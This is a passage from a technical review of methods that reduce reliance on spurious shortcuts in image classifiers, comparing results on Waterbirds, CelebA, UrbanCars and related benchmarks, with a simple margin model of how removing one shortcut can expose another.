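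SPARE performs slightly better than equal sampling of the true groups on Waterbirds but is about eight points worse on both new datasets. A good result on Waterbirds therefore does not reliably predict how well a method finds groups on other datasets. The new datasets are also hard for methods that are given the true groups, since equal sampling reaches only 69.9% on each.

Averaged over all methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of the number of groups, because the datasets differ in other ways. Experiments on the new datasets also used a network pretrained with CLIP instead of one pretrained on ImageNet. Sampling noise also explains part of the trend. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if a classifier's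 true accuracy were 80% on all 16 groups, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 4.5 points below that on average.

With four classes, improving worst-group accuracy also tended to reduce average accuracy more. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the choice of images to repeat matters more when the classes are harder to tell apart, because the network may learn little about what defines a class from unusual images. LBC's sampling could have this problem, because its small subgroups may contain odd images as well as true exceptions.

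Two versions of SpuCoSun differ only in the added objects, which allows a more controlled comparison of learning speed. In the fast version, all objects of a given type are the same kind of thing, such as golf balls. The slow version mixes three kinds, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls, which the network takes longer to learn. ERM had lower worst-group accuracy on the fast version (21.9%) than on the slow one (29.3%), but two of the methods that infer groups did better on the fast version. JTT reached 63.5% on the fast version and 55.8% on the slow one, and SPARE reached 66.3% and 62.2%. EIIL did about equally well on both.

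JTT and SPARE depend on signals from early in training. If the network learns the shortcut slowly, it already uses some of the right features by then, and its errors or outputs separate the groups less clearly. LBC doesn't depend on early training in the same way, and a captioner may well name a tennis ball or a basketball. But LBC would treat these as unrelated attributes, as it does "pool" and "pond".

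LBC's usual three clusters would also be too few for SpuCoSun, where each class has four groups, so at least one subgroup in each class would mix images from different groups. More clusters would allow a finer split, but their number is hard to choose without group labels. Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even when every candidate setting came from a carefully chosen range.

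### Whether larger models remove the problem

Much larger models with more varied training data might not need a repair method. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested this idea in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, using 194 public CLIP-style models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images by matching them to phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", without training on the benchmarks. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each design choice and performance, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

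| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model, otherwise matched | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row is the most informative because it compares models that share the same training data, architecture family and image format. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 such comparisons. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller one in 13. Size alone is therefore not a dependable remedy, though the larger models' average loss of 4.2 points doesn't show that size is reliably harmful.

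Training data made more difference. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to the filtering, although the two groups of models may differ in other ways. High overall accuracy did not guarantee high worst-group accuracy, as three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

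These models had never trained on CelebA or UrbanCars, so any shortcuts they used came from their web data. The ShortcutProbe paper includes a small comparison in which a larger model was trained on the biased dataset itself. Replacing the usual ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-152 raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 60.6% on CelebA but lowered it from 80.3% to 17.4% on Waterbirds. With ShortcutProbe, the Waterbirds figure rose only to 34.7%. The paper doesn't explain the drop, which unsuitable training settings could have caused. LBC's published results cover only ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether its gains would carry over to larger networks.

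## When the classifier moves to another shortcut

Retraining can reduce a classifier's reliance on one shortcut while increasing its reliance on another. It can also expose a second shortcut that the classifier used all along. LBC's results on CelebA could reflect either effect.

### Scores before and after LBC on CelebA

Zheng and colleagues found that the blond class's initially high spuriousness scores dropped sharply after LBC, while the non-blond class's low scores rose. On Waterbirds, the scores fell for both classes.

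The changes on CelebA fit the accuracy figures, since LBC raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy. If blond men were the worst group both times, accuracy on non-blond people must have fallen by about four points, or by more if LBC also recognized more blond women. Zheng and colleagues call the higher non-blond scores a side effect. After retraining, the spuriousness embeddings of non-blond images formed dense clusters, and several lay close to those of blond images.

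Every score stays near 0 while the classifier gets almost everyone in a class right, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies more on an attribute. Zheng and colleagues don't report LBC's accuracy for each CelebA group, but Alavi reports group accuracies for several other methods. The last two columns below show the scores those test accuracies would give if captions always identified gender correctly.

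| Method | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Gender score, non-blond | Gender score, blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.2% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 44.8% | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| ShortcutProbe | 82.4% | 92.0% | 98.4% | 88.3% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GroupDRO | 92.2% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 88.3% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DFR | 89.9% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 91.7% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Like LBC, ShortcutProbe has a lower score for blond people and a higher one for non-blond people, but the attribute is gender in both cases. Both ERM and ShortcutProbe are more likely to predict "blond" for women than for men. ERM misses 55.2% of blond men but mislabels few non-blond people. ShortcutProbe predicts "blond" more often, which lowers the error rate for blond men but raises it for non-blond women. The gap between the error rates for non-blond women and non-blond men grew from 3.2 to 9.6 points, but the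 ratio between them fell from 6.3 to 2.2. Whether reliance on gender grew among non-blond people therefore depends on whether it is measured by the difference or the ratio.

LBC probably also makes the classifier predict "blond" more often, because blond people make up only 15% of the training set but are likely to make up a larger share of LBC's batches. Some of the rise in the non-blond scores may come from this shift rather than a new shortcut. GroupDRO and DFR show that a classifier can improve on blond men without a higher gender score for non-blond people, but both methods used group labels.

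### Why LBC repeats the scoring

LBC rescores and relabels the images every round because Zheng and colleagues expected that reducing one kind of reliance might increase another. On CelebA, most non-blond images probably start in one cluster because their scores are low. Once some of those scores rise, k-means can split the class, and balanced sampling can include more of the images the network has begun to misclassify.

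It is unclear how much the repetition helps. The component tests on Waterbirds did not remove it, and the scores of non-blond people rose despite it. Comparing LBC with a version that relabels the images only once would measure the effect of repetition.

Repeating the scoring also takes more computing time than Zheng and colleagues' analysis suggests. They treat scoring as quick because running a network on an image takes much less time than training on it, but each round on CelebA scores all 162,770 training images, about 64 times the 2,560 it trains on. Rescoring every few rounds would save much of this time, though the labels would then be based on an earlier version of the network.

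LBC builds its list of attributes from the captions only once, so more rounds can't reveal a shortcut that the captions never mention. The scores, the subgroups and the pseudo-unbiased validation accuracy all depend on that list. If the network moved from water backgrounds to a shortcut missing from the list, every score could fall and LBC would appear to have succeeded. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a similar weakness in the usual tests of such methods, which confirm that a model avoids certain known shortcuts but not that it uses relevant features instead.

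*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports a shortcut of this kind in ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain LBC's networks. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre, often the name of a carton factory, but none of its validation photographs of cartons do. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A general-purpose captioner might easily describe such a photograph as a cardboard box without mentioning the watermark.

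### Two shortcuts in the same image

The paper's title refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. To study how suppressing one shortcut can make a classifier rely on another, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a controlled dataset for telling urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. They pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the class 95% of the time, and so does the object, independently of the background.

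Of the 4,000 training images in each class, 3,610 have the usual background and the usual object. Another 190 have an unusual background with the usual object, 190 have the usual background with an unusual object, and 10 have an unusual background and an unusual object. All four combinations are equally common in the test set.

Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images in which both the background and the object are misleading, so it can hide drops in accuracy when only one of them is. Li and colleagues therefore compute an average accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the training set. They then measure how far accuracy falls below this average when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are.

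Li and colleagues compared ERM with general data augmentation, edits aimed at particular shortcuts, methods that use shortcut labels and methods that infer them. LBC came later and is closest to the methods that infer labels. They report that many existing methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on another. Alavi's more recent experiments on UrbanCars show how large this effect can be. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, where 0 is best. It includes Sebra, which can also train without group labels, and Alavi's own method, PEEL, which randomly replaces backgrounds and objects in the training images.

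| Method | Weighted average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| JTT | 92.2% | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 |
| GroupDRO | 95.0% | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| PEEL | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

JTT and Sebra narrowed the background gap but widened the object gap. With JTT, accuracy on images with only an unusual object fell from 88.4% to 75.8%, although worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. Alavi chose JTT's stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, but the trade-off remained. The evidence is weaker for Sebra, whose object gap had a standard deviation of 8.0 points over three runs, compared with 4.7 for JTT.

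ShortcutProbe narrowed all three gaps without group labels, but it trained on validation images in which every combination of car, background and object was equally common. A validation set with the same correlations as the training set would have been a harder test.

Li and colleagues saw a more ambiguous trade-off on ImageNet when they trained a ResNet-50 on images in altered artistic styles, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture. Adding the watermark raised this model's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 without the style training, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But the watermark lowered its overall accuracy by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 without the style training, though its accuracy started lower, at 60.1%.

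Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble as a remedy. It needs a list of shortcuts but no shortcut labels for individual images. For each shortcut on the list, it edits training images to change that cue, for example by altering their style to change the texture. It also combines several last layers. They report that this reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once without trading one for another. But like GroupDRO, it can't help with a shortcut nobody has suspected.

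They chose known shortcuts partly because methods for unknown ones performed worse in their tests, and partly because no method can remove unknown shortcuts without further assumptions. Alavi proves a simple version of the second point. Suppose shape and colour each usually match the class. The data alone can't show whether shape defines the class and colour is the shortcut, or the reverse. On images where shape and colour disagree, the two interpretations give opposite answers. A classifier's accuracies on these images under the two interpretations add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other. LBC's scores have the same problem, because an attribute that changes accuracy may be part of what defines the class.

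### How removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi's theory explains how retraining can harm a group even if the classifier doesn't increase its reliance on any other shortcut. It describes a simplified linear classifier with one true feature and several shortcuts. For an image whose true feature points to the right class, the margin in favour of that class is

$$M = s_c + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{misleading}} s_j$$

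Here $s_c$ is the weight of the true feature and $s_j$ is the weight of shortcut $j$. The sums include only the shortcuts the classifier still uses. The classifier answers correctly if $M > 0$.

Suppose a classifier gives the true feature a weight of 1, the background 2.5 and a watermark 1.5. These are the margins before and after removing its reliance on one or both shortcuts.

| Misleading cues | Nothing removed | Background removed | Watermark removed | Both removed |
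|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| watermark | 2 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| background | 0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| both | −3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

At first, the classifier is right when only the watermark is misleading, because the background outweighs it. Removing the background shortcut lowers this group's margin from 2 to −0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong, but the worst margin over all groups improves from −3 to −0.5. In the model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can harm individual groups.

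The watermark's weight is 1.5 throughout, so the classifier has not moved to the watermark. But the background no longer compensates for a misleading watermark, so the classifier would now misclassify images that have one, and LBC's score for the watermark could still rise.

More generally, removing a shortcut that helps a correctly classified group causes the classifier to misclassify that group if the group's margin was no larger than the shortcut's weight. The classifier gets every group right only if the true feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the watermark in the example had a weight of 0.8, removing the background alone would be enough to get every group right.

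For logistic regression, each weight equals $\ln(\rho/(1-\rho))$, where $\rho$ is the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the class. The weights in the example correspond to about 73% agreement for the true feature, 92% for the background and 82% for the watermark. In simulations with 100,000 training examples, the rule and the fitted classifier gave different results in 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons.

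### Tests on photographs and artificial shortcuts

To test the theory on real photographs, Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background matched the bird in 95% of training images, and the presence or absence of a semi-transparent watermark matched the bird in 90%. Alavi removed a shortcut by randomizing that cue in every training image.

Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on the group where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on the group where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomized, to 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and to 98.2% when Alavi randomized both. On this dataset, removing the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy far more than it lowered accuracy on the group with only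 a misleading watermark, but that drop was consistent across five runs.

Artificial shortcuts produced much larger losses. Alavi marked photographs of cats and dogs with a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which matched the class 95% of the time. When one shortcut still misled the network, randomizing a helpful one reduced accuracy by 32.7 points on average. Alavi then added four more shortcuts and randomized only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups in which only the new shortcuts misled the network, so training it to ignore some shortcuts did not teach it to ignore the rest.

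The rule failed in one prediction, that a group would lose no accuracy if the only cues that mislead in it had already been randomized. Such groups lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to hard-to-recognize animals that the network had previously classified correctly with the help of the other shortcuts. Some loss of accuracy may therefore be unavoidable when a shortcut disappears and the true feature is weak.

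The theory's relevance to LBC is an inference, because Alavi's paper does not test LBC and its experiments edit images instead of relabelling them. The paper is also a recent preprint by a single author. Still, the formula for the weights suggests that if balanced sampling makes the background match the class exactly half the time, the background's weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, as it does with random edits.

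LBC's subgroups are imperfect, so its sampling would usually weaken a shortcut without removing it. If sampling reduced the background's agreement with the class from 92% to 70%, the background's weight would fall from 2.5 to 0.85. Images in which only the watermark is misleading would still be classified correctly, with a margin of 0.35, but the worst margin would improve only from −3 to −1.35. Imperfect subgroups could therefore reduce both the side effect and the benefit. Alavi's simulations are consistent with this, as editing half the training examples produced only 35% of the predicted losses.

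Another of Alavi's experiments offers some support for repeated scoring. One version of PEEL looks for shortcuts by comparing images that are difficult for the network with images it classifies confidently. In one run, this version found the watermark only in the second round, after retraining had removed the network's reliance on the background. Its captioner is told to mention any visible text or watermark, but LBC's is not, so repeating the scoring might not have the same benefit for LBC.

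### Reducing several shortcuts without naming them

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce reliance on several shortcuts without detecting them. They first trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, on different versions of ImageNet-9. The network did worse in tests with altered cues when the shortcut in its training images was the background than when it was a watermark. When the images had both shortcuts, its performance was in between. The weaker shortcut may have reduced reliance on the stronger one, or the network may have learned the combination as a third shortcut. Zhao and colleagues did not determine which explanation was right.

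The MiMu method trains two networks of the same design. The first uses a loss that penalizes confident errors, because networks that rely on shortcuts are often overconfident. The second learns from the true labels and the first network's predictions. While training the second network, MiMu randomly hides about 10% of the positions in its attention weights, which determine how much each patch influences the result. This prevents the network from always using the same region. MiMu also keeps the remaining weights close to the first network's.

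The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-9 with added watermarks. The altered test images have random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

| Method | Ordinary images | Random backgrounds | Random watermarks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.0% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| JTT | 98.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MiMu | 97.8% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

MiMu improved on ERM by 3.1 to 6.8 points in the three altered tests, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Training only the first network, without masking, gave 80.7% with random watermarks and 77.9% with both changes, so most of the gain doesn't depend on masking. These results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

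Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that MiMu works less well on combined shortcuts than on single ones. They suspect that a single image patch can contain information from several shortcuts, so masking patches can't separate them.

MiMu's experiments with text show a trade-off like the one on CelebA. The task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, and the shortcut is to answer "yes" when they share many words. On test pairs that share most of their words, MiMu raised accuracy from 23.2% to 54.6% for pairs with different meanings, but lowered it from 85.2% to 69.8% for pairs with the same meaning. As with blond hair, part of the improvement probably came from giving one answer, in this case "yes", less often.

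### Checking whether reliance has moved

After retraining, one should recompute the scores for every class and attribute, including those that were low before. Using the same held-out images for the old and new classifiers makes the scores comparable. It also helps to list the two accuracies behind each score, because a score can rise when errors become more common, as the CelebA example shows. If the captioner accepts instructions, asking it about text, borders and other marks may reveal shortcuts that ordinary captions miss.

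The next step is to report accuracy for every group, with the number of images in each. Worst-group accuracy alone would have made JTT look like a clear success on UrbanCars. Accuracy estimates are less precise for small groups, though. With the 125 images per group in the UrbanCars test set, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.7 points. Each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, so five such attributes and two classes make 64 groups.

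Shortcuts also need to be tested together. On UrbanCars, ERM's accuracy fell by 61.4 points when both the background and the object were unusual, while the separate drops for each add up to 18.4 points. If natural images don't include enough rare combinations, testers can add edited ones. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), for example, replaces the background in UrbanCars images while keeping the same car and object. For the combined test, it also removes the object.

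Such tests should measure changes in the classifier's confidence as well as changes in its answers. Suppose the true feature has a weight of 1 and two shortcuts have weights of 0.8 each. When both shortcuts favour the right class, the margin is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Reversing either one reduces the margin to 1, so the answer stays the same and a test that only counts changed answers doesn't detect either shortcut. Reversing both reduces the margin to −0.6, which makes the answer wrong. If the margin is the log-odds of the right class, as in a logistic classifier, the probability of that class falls from 93% to 73% after one reversal and to 35% after both.

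Alavi observed this effect in the experiment with eight shortcuts. A test that counted changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, because the remaining shortcuts outweighed the one that had changed, but a test based on the margin detected all eight.

Measuring confidence can also produce false alarms, because almost any large edit changes the classifier's confidence somewhat. The best comparison is an edit of the same kind that should make no difference, such as replacing one water background with another. When Alavi used slight blurring and brightness changes for comparison, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits. With comparison edits of the same kind, it flagged none.

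The edit must also change the intended cue. In Alavi's experiments, only 14% to 43% of the automatically generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the background from one type to the other. If most edits leave the shortcut in place, a small change in the classifier's confidence is weak evidence of whether it relies on the shortcut.
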